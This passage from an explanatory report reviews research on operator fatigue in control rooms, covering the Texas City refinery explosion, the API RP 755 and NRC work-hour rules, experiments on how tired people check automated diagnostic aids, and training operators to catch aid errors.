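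The best evidence that such scores relate to real accidents comes from American railways. Hursh and colleagues applied the model to the work histories of train crews in about 1,400 accidents. Accidents caused by human error became more likely as the crews' predicted effectiveness fell, while other accidents did not. This supports using the model to compare rotas, though driving a train differs from supervising a control room.

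The software usually estimates sleep from the rota. It does not account for whether an operator has a new baby, slept through the afternoon or has drunk four cups of coffee. People also differ consistently in how badly the same sleep loss affects them. Two operators on the same rota get the same score, so a manager can use the score to choose between rotas but not to decide which operator is fit to work tonight.

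### Measuring sleepiness

The psychomotor vigilance test is the usual reaction-time test in sleep research. A person watches a small display for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a counter appears, at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The test takes almost no learning, so researchers can repeat it every few hours without practice hiding the effects of fatigue.

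Sleepiness scales take only seconds to complete. The Stanford scale has seven levels, from feeling active and wide awake to being almost asleep. The Karolinska scale has nine, and people use it to rate how sleepy they felt over the last few minutes. The highest level means they were fighting to stay awake.

A wrist recorder logs movement for days or weeks, and software classes long still periods as sleep. Marino and colleagues compared such recorders with brain recordings in 2013. The recorders correctly identified 97 per cent of the time asleep but only 33 per cent of the time awake, because people often lie still while awake. An operator who spends the day in bed struggling to sleep before a night shift could therefore appear well rested. Eye-closure monitoring uses a camera to measure the share of time that the eyelids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil.

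| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss in a control room | Where most of the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-time test | Slow or missed responses | Whether the operator can still diagnose a fault | Sleep laboratories and transport |
| Sleepiness scales | How sleepy people feel | Impairment people have got used to, or don't want to admit | Sleep laboratories and shift workers |
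| Wrist recorder | When and roughly how long people sleep | How impaired they are now | Comparisons with brain recordings during sleep |
| Eye closure | Drowsiness close to sleep | Lapses with the eyes open, and faces turned away from the camera | Drivers and driving simulators |

None of these measures has an agreed cut-off beyond which an operator is unfit to run a plant. To set one, researchers would need to test the same operators rested and tired on a full-scale simulator, and check whether they miss or misdiagnose more faults when their scores are worse. Experiments in which tired people use automation come closer to this than a reaction-time test alone.

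### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after a maintenance shutdown. For three hours, liquid flowed into a distillation tower but not out. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid escaped and ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the day shift's control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and three colleagues had done so for 31, 33 and 37 days. After his shift and commute, the control-room operator had at most 11 hours a day for meals, family, chores and sleep. He reported sleeping five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than usual, and said that he rarely took breaks and that he ate in front of the control panel. BP had no policy on fatigue, and its union contract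 set a minimum number of weekly hours but no maximum.

The investigators used a method from NASA and the US National Transportation Safety Board to assess whether the conditions for fatigue were present and whether fatigue affected what people did. The work schedules show that the conditions were almost certainly present.

The effect on the operators' actions is harder to establish. Pressure in the tower spiked several times that day, and each time the crew lowered it without working out why it had risen. The CSB regarded this fixation on a symptom as a typical effect of fatigue and concluded that fatigue "likely" contributed. But rested people fixate too, and the CSB found other good explanations. BP had not trained its control-room operators on the danger of overfilling a tower or on comparing the flow into it with the flow out, and they had no simulator. One person was running three units,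 although earlier reviews had called for a second person during start-up. A supervisor who phoned in shortly after 1 p.m. also concentrated on the pressure and suggested opening a bypass valve, though he depended on what the crew told him and may have been tired as well.

The evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than "likely", because nobody had measured the operators' sleep or alertness. There was also no comparison with a rested crew that had the same training and instruments and went through the same start-up.

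The report's sleep debt of 43.5 hours is 1.5 hours multiplied by 29 nights, which assumes that every lost hour carries forward in full. In the basic two-process model, sleep pressure at bedtime settles at 0.71 for someone who sleeps five and a half hours a night, compared with 0.66 for someone who sleeps seven, and it is no higher on day 29 than on day 4. The experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues supports a growing impairment, but it lasted only two weeks. The operator was therefore probably more impaired than the basic model implies, but the 43.5-hour figure doesn't show by how much.

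The crew may also have suffered from different kinds of fatigue. The control-room operator worked the day shift, so his main problem would have been weeks of short sleep. The night lead operator, who had put the first liquid into the tower, also had to work against the body clock.

### The dispute over API Recommended Practice 755

Neither the US workplace safety agency nor the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, had guidelines on fatigue in refineries. In 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked API and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together that would at least limit hours and days of work. API published *Recommended Practice 755* (RP 755), which is voluntary, in April 2010. API's page on RP 755 (2010) describes it as intended for people who commute daily to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites.

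RP 755 is built around a fatigue risk management system, a company programme that covers limits on hours, staffing, training, the work environment and incident investigation. The first edition allowed up to seven 12-hour shifts in a row during normal operation and 14 during a maintenance shutdown.

The CSB staff's 2013 *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* severely criticized API's RP 755. The staff objected to the makeup of the committee that wrote it, which had 15 to 20 industry representatives and, at the start, at most three from the union, which walked out in August 2009. They also objected that API had used "should", which marks a suggestion in such standards, instead of "shall", which marks a requirement, for most parts of the management system, including written policies and checks on staffing. Their third objection was that RP 755 required workers to report when they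 were too tired to work safely, although people judge their own fatigue badly, as API's technical guide acknowledged.

The most serious criticism concerned the limits on hours. API's technical guide linked more than five consecutive 12-hour days to reduced safety, yet RP 755 allowed seven. The guide justified this on the grounds that a company with a good management system could safely allow some flexibility. CSB staff replied that API had no evidence for this, and that RP 755 didn't require companies to have the whole system. They also pointed out that the limits were loosest around shutdowns and restarts, when the risk is highest. According to a chemical industry safety body they cited, 60 to 75 per cent of major incidents in continuous processes happened outside routine operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had separately warned that regularly working to the limits would be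 unacceptable in the UK.

API's supporters argued that hours are only part of the problem. The American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine (ACOEM, 2013) replied that alertness also depends on the time of day, the task, the home and the person's health, and that training and self-reporting matter as much as the rest of the programme. The two-process model supports the point about time of day, since working twelve hours is harder at night than by day. But ACOEM did not defend the limits themselves. The National Sleep Foundation also favoured managing fatigue as a whole, but it called the limits excessive and wanted the management system to be compulsory.

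The American National Standards Institute, which had approved RP 755, noted that nobody had appealed against it or asked for its withdrawal. This is a fair point against critics of the procedure, but it doesn't settle whether the hours RP 755 allows are safe, because the institute takes no position on the technical content of standards.

API issued a second edition in 2019. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that it was meant to tighten the limits on consecutive hours and days. For 12-hour shifts in normal operation, however, the maximum work set (the hours worked between two longer breaks) rose from 84 to 92 hours, and the minimum break after it fell from 36 to 34 hours. Seven 12-hour shifts total 84 hours, so the new limit allows eight hours of overruns but not an eighth full shift. Its practical effect depends on how often people working seven shifts were already staying late. API (2019)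 presented the change as a way to reduce misunderstanding.

The Board accepted the new edition and closed its recommendation in January 2021. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) notes that the union had taken part this time, that several uses of "should" had become "shall", and that API had made exceptions with the greatest fatigue risk harder to approve. It also lists references to objective, validated tools for assessing individuals. These changes address much of the 2013 criticism of the committee, the wording and the reliance on self-assessment. The summary mentions "increased flexibility and clarity" on hours but does not explain why a longer work set and a shorter break were acceptable.

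### Limits in US nuclear plants

Nuclear operators work under binding limits, which the eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* sets out. For a control-room operator on 12-hour shifts, they are:

| Period | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | At most 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | At most 26 hours |
| Any 7 days | At most 72 hours |
| Between shifts | At least 10 hours off, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
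| Any 9 days | At least one break of 34 hours |
| Over several weeks | An average of 2.5 days off a week, or of no more than 54 hours' work |
| First 60 days of a reactor shutdown | 3 days off in every 15, instead of the long-run average |

The Texas City schedule would have exceeded the 72-hour limit in its first week, as would the seven consecutive 12-hour shifts that RP 755 allows. The limit still applies when a reactor is shut down for maintenance.

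The long-run rule in the original regulations specified only days off. The industry's trade body asked the NRC to replace this requirement with an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter (Federal Register, 2011). The NRC kept days off as one option and added the average as another, but limited the averaging period to six weeks. For people on 12-hour shifts, the two options allow the same number of hours, since 4.5 shifts a week is 54 hours. For those on 8-hour shifts, who need only one day off a week, the average allows six more hours a week than the days-off option.

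These numerical limits are the same for day and night work. The regulations also require companies to schedule shifts to prevent impairment from fatigue, which should cover the order of shifts. But an operator who sleeps four hours in a hot bedroom between two night shifts can still be within every numerical limit. Companies may also exclude shift handover time from the hours they count.

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed changes to these rules as part of a larger revision of security and fitness-for-duty requirements prompted by an executive order. One change would add an exception for when staff must stay on site because of something outside the plant's control, such as a storm, an epidemic or a failure of local infrastructure. The plant could then use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days, instead of having to grant waivers from the normal limits. It would have to ask the NRC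 for an exemption for anything longer.

The exception is modeled on the exemptions that the NRC granted during the COVID-19 pandemic, which allowed up to 86 hours of work in seven days. People who live on site don't commute, so they could sleep more, but they may sleep badly in temporary quarters close to their work. The exception would apply just when a storm or an epidemic made it hardest to bring in a rested replacement.

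The other main change would end the annual fatigue reports that companies send to the NRC, though companies would still keep the records and inspectors could ask to see them. The NRC argues that waivers have been few and have become rarer since the rules took effect in 2009, and it takes this as a sign that the limits are reducing fatigue. But the reports count hours worked, not hours slept, so the low number of waivers shows that plants can staff their shifts within the limits, not that operators are rested. Without the reports, the NRC would also find it harder to notice a rise in waivers across many plants at once.

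Public comment closed on 27 July 2026. *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported both changes as proposals that month. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. In mid-November, the fatigue changes still appeared to be awaiting a final decision, and the existing limits and annual reports remained in force.

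## How fatigue changes the supervision of automation

Limits on working hours reduce fatigue, but a plant that runs all night will still have tired operators supervising its automation. Suppose the level in the feed tank starts to fall at five in the morning, and the decision aid wrongly reports a blocked inlet. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or open the readings that would contradict it.

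Tired operators may accept an automated aid's advice without checking it, because checking takes effort, they have little to spare, and the aid has usually been right. If so, a plant is most exposed to the aid's mistakes at night. Alternatively, operators who feel tired may check more because they know they might slip. Two earlier studies offer some indirect support for this second possibility, since people took fewer risks after going without sleep for up to 36 hours.

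### Hockey's compensatory control model

Most research on how fatigue affects the supervision of automation starts from the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey set out in 1997. In familiar work under normal conditions, people compare their results with their goals and correct small deviations with little effort. When the work gets harder or they get tired, these corrections are no longer enough, and they notice that they have to try harder. They can then put in extra effort to maintain the standard, or lower the standard and accept slower or rougher work. Nobody can sustain extra effort for long, so people who choose it direct it toward the goals they think matter most.

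The model therefore predicts that a tired operator's performance on the main task will look normal for some time, while fatigue affects the operator in other ways. The operator may forget log entries, or watch one trend instead of comparing three. The work feels harder, and afterwards the operator may avoid anything demanding. A company that judged its operators only by whether production stayed on target would not notice these effects until the fatigue was severe.

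Hockey, Wastell and Sauer tested the model in 1998. Sixteen people ran a simulated process after normal sleep and after a night without sleep, using two interfaces. Losing a night's sleep did not affect their performance on the main task. With the interface that gave people less control, sleep loss changed their strategy and made them worse at side tasks, including responding to alarms and remembering to do things at set times. The people who best maintained their performance on the main task reported the largest increases in effort.

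The model allows either prediction, because checking an aid's diagnosis could be part of the main task, which tired people protect, or a chore that they drop to save effort. Which of these it is depends on what the operator believes the job to be.

### The same aid by day and by night

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared the two predictions directly in an experiment published in 2011. They used the simulated life-support system from the three-aid experiment, with 32 engineering students. Half the students had the least automated of the three aids, which only diagnosed faults, and half had the most automated, which also dealt with them.

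Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half of them did the day session first. They got up at 8 a.m. before each session, which the researchers checked with a wrist recorder, so they had been awake for about 20 hours when the night session began. In each session they worked by hand for 40 minutes, with the aid for two hours, and by hand again for 40 minutes. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of its last block in the second session, when it got one wrong.

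The students were clearly tired at night. They rated their sleepiness at 4.7 on the seven-level Stanford scale, against 2.4 by day, and their average reaction time rose from 293 to 309 milliseconds. Yet they checked the aid more:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

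The extra three seconds are weak evidence of care, because tired people may just work more slowly. The share of readings checked is better evidence, because slowness alone would not make anyone check more of them. That share also helps explain the errors. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault during the day, the seven students who were misled had checked 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings, while the nine who rejected the diagnosis had checked them all. The degree of automation did not detectably affect checking or commission errors.

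The researchers tested the difference in errors with an analysis of variance, a method designed for measurements and not for yes-or-no results. Fisher's exact test suits small counts better. It assumes that eight of the 32 students would have followed the wrong diagnosis at any hour, and works out how often chance would divide those eight between day and night at least as unevenly as seven to one. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n,

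p = 2 × [C(16, 7) × C(16, 1) + C(16, 8) × C(16, 0)] ÷ C(32, 8) = 0.037

Chance would therefore produce such a split about one time in 27. But the result is fragile, because p would have been 0.11 if one more student had followed the aid at night.

A bigger problem is that the wrong diagnosis always came in the second session. Students who received it at night had therefore first used the aid when rested, and those who received it by day had first used it when tired. The published averages suggest that this order affected how much students checked. The 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day checked about 87 per cent of the necessary readings in that session. The average for all 32 students by day was 92 per cent, so the other 16, who were using the aid for the first time, must have checked about 97 per cent, as much as students checked at night.

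Rested students who were new to the aid were as careful as tired ones. Rested students who had already spent a session with an aid that was never wrong checked less. Fatigue may have kept students from becoming complacent without making them more careful than they were at the start. Or students who had first used the aid at four in the morning may have relaxed when they came back rested. Testing another group with both sessions by day would help separate these explanations.

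The instructions also matter. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, which in Hockey's terms made checking part of the main task. An operator whose manager asks mainly about production might treat checking as a task they can drop.

### What the extra care cost

The students' caution had drawbacks that fit Hockey's model. They rated both workload and effort higher at night. By day, the aid shortened their response time to the simulation's pop-up icon from 2.01 to 1.91 seconds. At night, these responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid. The students logged carbon dioxide levels, the other side task, as punctually at night as by day.

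In the main task, students whose aid dealt with the faults identified them as quickly at night as by day. Students whose aid only diagnosed the faults were slower at night in the first block with the aid, but caught up later.

The ranking reversed when the researchers took the aid away for the last 40 minutes. Students who had used the more automated aid took much longer to identify faults at night than by day, while the others had no greater difficulty at night. This is consistent with the meta-analysis on degree of automation, with tiredness making the effect worse. The statistical support is borderline (p = 0.05 for the time to identify a fault and between 0.05 and 0.09 for the time with oxygen out of range). If the pattern is real, the most automated aid gives night-shift operators the most help while it works, but they are also worst off without it if it stops.

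### Naval operators awake for a day and a night

The prediction that tired people check more assumes that they can tell when they are impaired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), a naval study, measured this more directly. Active-duty military personnel who had trained for the job searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Of the 41 people tested, the analysis included the 36 who had verifiably stayed awake.

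Software cued possible targets with a dashed circle, and participants accepted or rejected each cue. The software missed some targets and cued some harmless objects, at a constant rate. Participants searched at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without caffeine or naps. Everyone did one of the first two searches without cues and the other three with them. By the last search, they rated their sleepiness at about 8 on the nine-level Karolinska scale.

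| | Alert, no cues | Alert, with cues | 12.30 a.m., with cues | 7 a.m. next day, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Correct cues rejected | n/a | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong cues accepted | n/a | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Trust in the cues, from 1 to 7 | n/a | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Accuracy of confidence | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

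The results can't show whether the cues kept tired people's performance up, because nobody searched without cues when tired. The cues had made no difference when participants were alert. They might still have helped only when people were tired, but an earlier study by the same team makes this less likely, because trained operators in it kept up their performance through a similar night without cues. Smith and colleagues attribute the sustained performance mostly to experience and to practice at the search task, which would also explain why people got faster.

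The steady hit rate is also less precise than it looks. Each search contained only five targets of the scored type, so one miss lowered a person's score by 20 percentage points. Scores had a spread of about 26 points between people, so each group average could be off by about nine points either way.

The reliance results give little support to either prediction. There is fairly good evidence that people kept rejecting correct cues at the same rate, but the evidence on whether they kept accepting wrong cues at the same rate is inconclusive. Smith and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change. A factor of 10 means the data fit one ten times better than the other. For accepting wrong cues, the factor was 1.01, so the data fit both about equally well. The researchers interpret this as no change, but the result does not establish whether the rate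 changed.

Trust did fall between the alert search and the last one, and the evidence for this drop was stronger, with a factor of 25. Fatigue may have caused it, but the last search was also everyone's third with the cues. By then each person had seen the software circle many harmless objects, which is a good reason to trust it less. The researchers argue for fatigue because ratings of familiarity with the cues didn't change. That argument is weak, because a person can learn that a system makes mistakes without feeling more familiar with it. To test whether fatigue was the cause, another group could do the same searches on several mornings after a full night's sleep.

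### Knowing that you are tired, and knowing when you are wrong

Participants rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. The accuracy of confidence in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct detection received a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 would mean that the ratings separated the two perfectly, and 0.5 that they did no better than chance. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70. Confidence in correct detections stayed the same, while average confidence in false detections rose from 2.11 to 2.46.

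These people knew they were sleepy and still became a little surer of their mistakes, which limits how much caution can help. A tired operator can decide to check everything more carefully, as the students with the life-support system apparently did. This works when there are only a few readings and enough time to check them all. In an alarm flood, the operator has to choose which diagnoses to doubt, and that takes the kind of judgement that got worse in the naval study.

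The drop was modest. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, a study of how people rate their own performance on five tests, describes earlier research on whether sleep loss impairs this judgement as limited and conflicting. A plant therefore should not count on tired operators to know when they need a second opinion.

### Predicting who will miss a failure

Griffiths and colleagues at the University of Western Australia ran two experiments on simulated air traffic control to look for signs that could warn a supervisor when an operator is likely to miss the next failure. Much like panel operators, the students in the experiments watched automation do most of the work and stepped in when it left something undone.

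The first experiment is Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues' *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024), in which 102 students used automation that kept aircraft apart by changing their altitude. The automation missed some conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close), which the students had to resolve themselves. The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust from time to time.

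The second study, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues' *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), had 204 students. Half used the same automation as before. The other half used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths but left the student to decide whether they would conflict. Over 90 minutes, the automation missed six of 30 conflicts. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The failures came about three minutes after a rating, on average. Nobody had lost a night's sleep, so the fatigue was mostly the kind that builds up over a few hours of work.

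The researchers separated between-person results, which compare students with one another, from within-person results, which compare students with their own averages. In the 2025 experiment, within-person differences accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in whether students resolved a missed conflict and 85 per cent of the variation in how fast they did it, so differences between students explained less than half of either.

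| A rating above the student's own average | 2024: time to resolve a missed conflict | 2025: odds of resolving it, per point |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Faster, in people with low average fatigue | 1.40 times lower |
| Trust | Slower, in people with average or high trust | 1.36 times higher |
| Workload | No effect | 1.75 times lower |

The 2025 figures refer to odds, so the effects sound larger than they are. If a student usually resolves 70 per cent of missed conflicts, the odds are 70 to 30, and one extra point of fatigue lowers the percentage resolved to 62.5. Students who were more tired on average than others also did worse, but the effect was smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.13 per point.

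Trust reduced speed in the first experiment and increased the number of conflicts resolved in the second. These are different measures, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. The closest comparison is the speed of students with the higher degree of automation, which both experiments measured under nearly the same conditions. The second experiment found that neither trust nor fatigue affected that speed, so the first result failed to replicate. Nobody has yet tried to replicate the second result.

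Both results could still be true. A student's trust may rise because they have stopped checking, which would slow their response when the automation misses a conflict. It may also rise because they have learned where the automation fails and therefore where to look. A single trust rating is the same in both cases, so it is a poor warning signal on its own.

There are two more reasons for caution about the 2025 results. Besides the effect of automation, the main analysis estimated 24 effects on performance. Four were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The models also had no separate term for time. Fatigue usually rises during a session, and students may also become bored or trust the automation less as it goes on. Griffiths and colleagues tested each rating in its own model, which can't show which of these changes was responsible.

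### Automation that adapts to the operator

Griffiths and colleagues want such predictions for adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the state of the person supervising it. A trigger based on performance reacts only after performance has begun to decline. One based on heart rate or pupil size may act earlier, but many things besides fatigue affect both measures. Operators' ratings of their own fatigue might also give early warning, but operators would have to stop work every few minutes to provide them and might hesitate to report fatigue if it counted against them.

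Any trigger would have to use each operator's own baseline. Suppose that two operators both rate their fatigue at 5. Ann usually gives 3, Ben usually gives 6, and the average for all operators is 4.5. A trigger set at 5 would treat them alike. By the 2025 estimates, Ann's odds of missing a failure are nearly twice Ben's, because she is two points above her own average while he is one point below his:

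1.40³ ÷ 1.13³ = 1.9

(The exponents are 3 because the two differ by three points both in their usual rating and in their distance from it.)

Deciding what the automation should do when the trigger fires is harder. Taking over more of the work lightens the load on a tired operator. But in the 2025 experiment, students with the higher degree of automation took 12 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, and in the life-support experiment, tired students had the most trouble returning to manual control after using the more automated aid. Handing work back to keep the operator involved adds to the workload of someone who is already struggling, and higher workload predicted more missed conflicts.

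None of these experiments tested an answer, because the automation in all of them behaved the same however tired people were. A finding that tired people miss more failures doesn't show that changing the automation would help them. A simpler option is for the trigger to bring forward a break or call a colleague to the desk, which avoids the choice between more and less automation and does little harm when the warning is false. False warnings would be common, since even when tired, the student in the example who goes from 70 to 62.5 per cent still resolves most of the missed conflicts.

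### Shift workers in real plants

Experienced operators differ from these students in ways that could matter. They work nights for years, and often lose a little sleep over many days instead of a whole night at once. They also know their plant far better. But the students in the life-support experiment had practised every type of fault in advance and dealt with one about every seven minutes. Harrison and Horne concluded in a 2000 review that short-term sleep loss does little harm to rule-based logical tasks, because people find them interesting and make an effort. Sleep loss did impair decisions that involved surprises, changing a plan or ignoring distractions, all of which can occur in a rare plant upset.

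In the closest test with industrial operators, Sallinen and colleagues in 2004 had 12 people run a simulated distillation process for 12-hour day shifts. According to *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, the operators worked at an oil refinery and slept for 7.1 hours before some shifts and 3.7 hours before others. The shorter sleep made them sleepier, as measured by their own ratings and by recordings of brain activity and eye movements, but did not significantly affect the share of time that production was at zero. This result agrees with Hockey's prediction about main tasks, though 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

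Sallinen and colleagues also found that slow, monotonous work made operators about as sleepy as the short night did, and that a 15-minute period with alarms made them less sleepy for a while. This effect of alarms may explain why the students checked so carefully at night, since every diagnosis in their experiment came with an alarm and required a response. The students' experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a tired operator watches a plant when no alarm is sounding.

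*Three-process model of supervisory activity over 24 hours* (1998) describes a study of an automated workshop in a chemical plant, which recorded every screen page that eight experienced controllers called up during 18 shifts. The controllers gathered a great deal of information at the start of each shift, even at four in the morning, but the amount fell rapidly as the shift went on. Their activity was lowest at night and highest in the afternoon.

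An earlier French study, *Horaires de travail et organisation de l'activité de surveillance* (de Terssac, Queinnec and Thon, 1983), suggests that night work changes how operators monitor as well as how much information they take in. Process operators took in very different amounts of information on different shifts, and in the middle of the night they reorganised their monitoring to give priority to different readings. This resembles the change of strategy in Hockey's model.

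Operators who view fewer screens are not necessarily supervising worse. They may have less to look up because they have just studied the whole plant at handover, and there may be less to do at night. Neither study measured whether operators missed anything. But if operators look at less of the process in the small hours, they are more likely to miss a leak that the software has not reported, even if they carefully check the diagnoses it does report. Tired operators might therefore make fewer commission errors but more omission errors.

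Work in the early hours can also be so light that the main difficulty is staying awake. Jensen (2015), in *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, asked reactor operators at a US nuclear plant to rate their alertness and recent workload every 20 minutes over nine shifts. Only 19 of the 560 alertness ratings were low enough to suggest that the operator was struggling to stay awake. All 19 came on night shifts, from about 3 a.m. onwards, and 17 followed a period of low workload.

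The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often workload was low at that hour. The trend across all 95 ratings from the second half of the night is a better guide. Each extra point on the 13-level workload scale went with about a third of a point more alertness on a nine-point scale. Jensen concludes that managers should keep operators busy with work or other stimulating activities. However, drowsiness could also lower workload, since a drowsy operator may find less to do. The study probably understates the problem, because the observer relieved the operators' boredom by handing them a form every 20 minutes. Some operators stop trying to stay alert when nobody is watching. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for two years in the late 1980s after it found operators inattentive on the night shift.

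Adding automation to a plant's night shift may remove the work that was keeping the operator awake between 3 and 6 a.m. The students' results can't show this risk.

None of these field studies involved a decision aid that could be wrong, so it is still unknown whether experienced operators check such an aid more or less at night. A plant that logs which readings its operators open could begin to find out by comparing how the same operators check similar faults by day and by night. It could also compare quiet hours by day and by night to see whether operators look at the plant at all when the aid is reporting nothing.

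## Training operators for faults and for wrong advice

New operators have to learn how the process works, how to trace a fault, and how their decision aid can fail. For the leaking feed tank, they need to know that the level can stay steady despite a leak, that they should compare inflow with outflow when the alarm sounds, and that a stuck flow meter could make the aid report the wrong fault.

### Better diagnosis without better understanding

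In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues trained 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, aged 16 to 22. They used a version of the simulated life-support system from the three-aid experiment, but without a decision aid. Everyone had about four hours of training, which covered the procedures for five faults. Nineteen trainees spent 25 minutes of that time on six rules of thumb, drawn from an analysis of errors in earlier experiments. One rule warned against confusing one fault with another. The other 20 spent those 25 minutes learning how the European space programme recruits astronauts.

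Everyone took a test a week later:

| | With the rules | Procedures only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 30% | 48% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44% | 58% |
| Control failures, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge of the process, out of 21 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Fatigue, from 0 to 100 | 54 | 37 |

Trainees with the rules diagnosed faults better than those without them, even faults they had never seen, but did not understand the process any better. They also felt more tired and were worse at keeping the system stable during new faults. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, because those for diagnosis called for reflection and those for control called for action.

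During the test, the rules were on a card beside each screen, on three posters and on a large projection on the wall. The results therefore show how people perform with reminders in view, not how well they remembered the rules. A control room could put up the same posters, but a company shouldn't expect the same benefit from 25 minutes of teaching alone.

### Practised faults and new ones

One way to teach diagnosis is to repeat the likely faults until trainees know them well. Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues compared this with two other methods in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*. Forty engineering and technical students completed the experiment, again without a decision aid.

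The drill group practised each of five faults five times, following a fixed sequence of steps. A second group practised each fault three times, concentrating in turn on keeping the system stable and on finding the fault. A third group did the same exercises as the second and also had training in situation awareness. The instructor froze the simulation, asked what a reading was, what it meant and what to do next, and then discussed the answers. The training took the same time for everyone.

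The students took tests immediately afterwards, two weeks later and six weeks later. These are the average shares of wrong diagnoses over the three tests:

| Training | Practised faults | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | 35% | 48% |
| Changing emphasis | 47% | 43% |
| Changing emphasis and situation awareness | 53% | 47% |

Drill prepared trainees best for the faults they had practised. Its advantage over situation awareness training was largest immediately after training, when the drill group got 22 per cent wrong and the situation awareness group got 50 per cent wrong.

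Burkolter and colleagues conclude that situation awareness training helped with new faults, but the evidence is weak. The group given this training did better on new faults than on practised ones, while the drill group did the reverse. However, the two groups were almost equally accurate on new faults, and most of the contrast comes from the situation awareness group's poor results on practised faults. That group made the fewest wrong diagnoses of new faults in the last test (36 per cent, against 46 for drill), but with 13 or 14 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The training also did not raise scores on a test of situation awareness, so it is harder to attribute any benefit to awareness.

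Burkolter and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kluge and Burkolter that compared drill with two other methods. One was error training, which lets people make mistakes and learn from them, and the other combined procedures with rules about common errors. Drill was again clearly the best method for practised faults.

A plant can therefore drill its operators on the faults it expects, but it has little evidence on how to prepare them for unexpected ones. These experiments also don't show whether people who diagnose faults well by hand will reject a wrong diagnosis from an aid, because none of the participants had one.

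### Warning people and letting them see an error

The simplest way to teach people that an aid can be wrong is to tell them. In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether that is enough. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and advised on repairs. All of them were told that the aid might fail, and one of the two groups also saw it make some wrong diagnoses during training.

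In the test that followed, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but still incompletely. Five people, about 21 per cent of all participants, followed a wrong diagnosis. These five had generally checked less than the others.

Five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking. If the groups were equal in size, a split of four to one would have given a p-value of about 0.32, and only a split of five to zero would have been significant.

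Trainees who are only warned about errors learn that they happen, but not what one looks like. Those who have accepted a wrong diagnosis have also seen the readings that contradicted it, and know what happens when the repair fails. A warning is also easy to discount, because every correct diagnosis afterwards makes it seem less relevant. However, these experiments compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of a wrong diagnosis, so they can't show that warnings are useless.

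### The lesson is specific to the failure

An aid can also fail by missing a fault. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment with another 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following instructions. Everyone was again told that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training. They had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute session, so they knew about both misses.

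The test had 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and met misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |

People whose training had included faults the aid missed looked at the system more while the aid was reporting nothing, and far fewer of them overlooked the first missed fault. The difference, 8 of 10 people against 2 of 11, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The other group had caught up by the second missed fault, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. With training, people learned it one failure earlier, which is valuable in a plant, where the first failure may be the only one in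 an operator's career.

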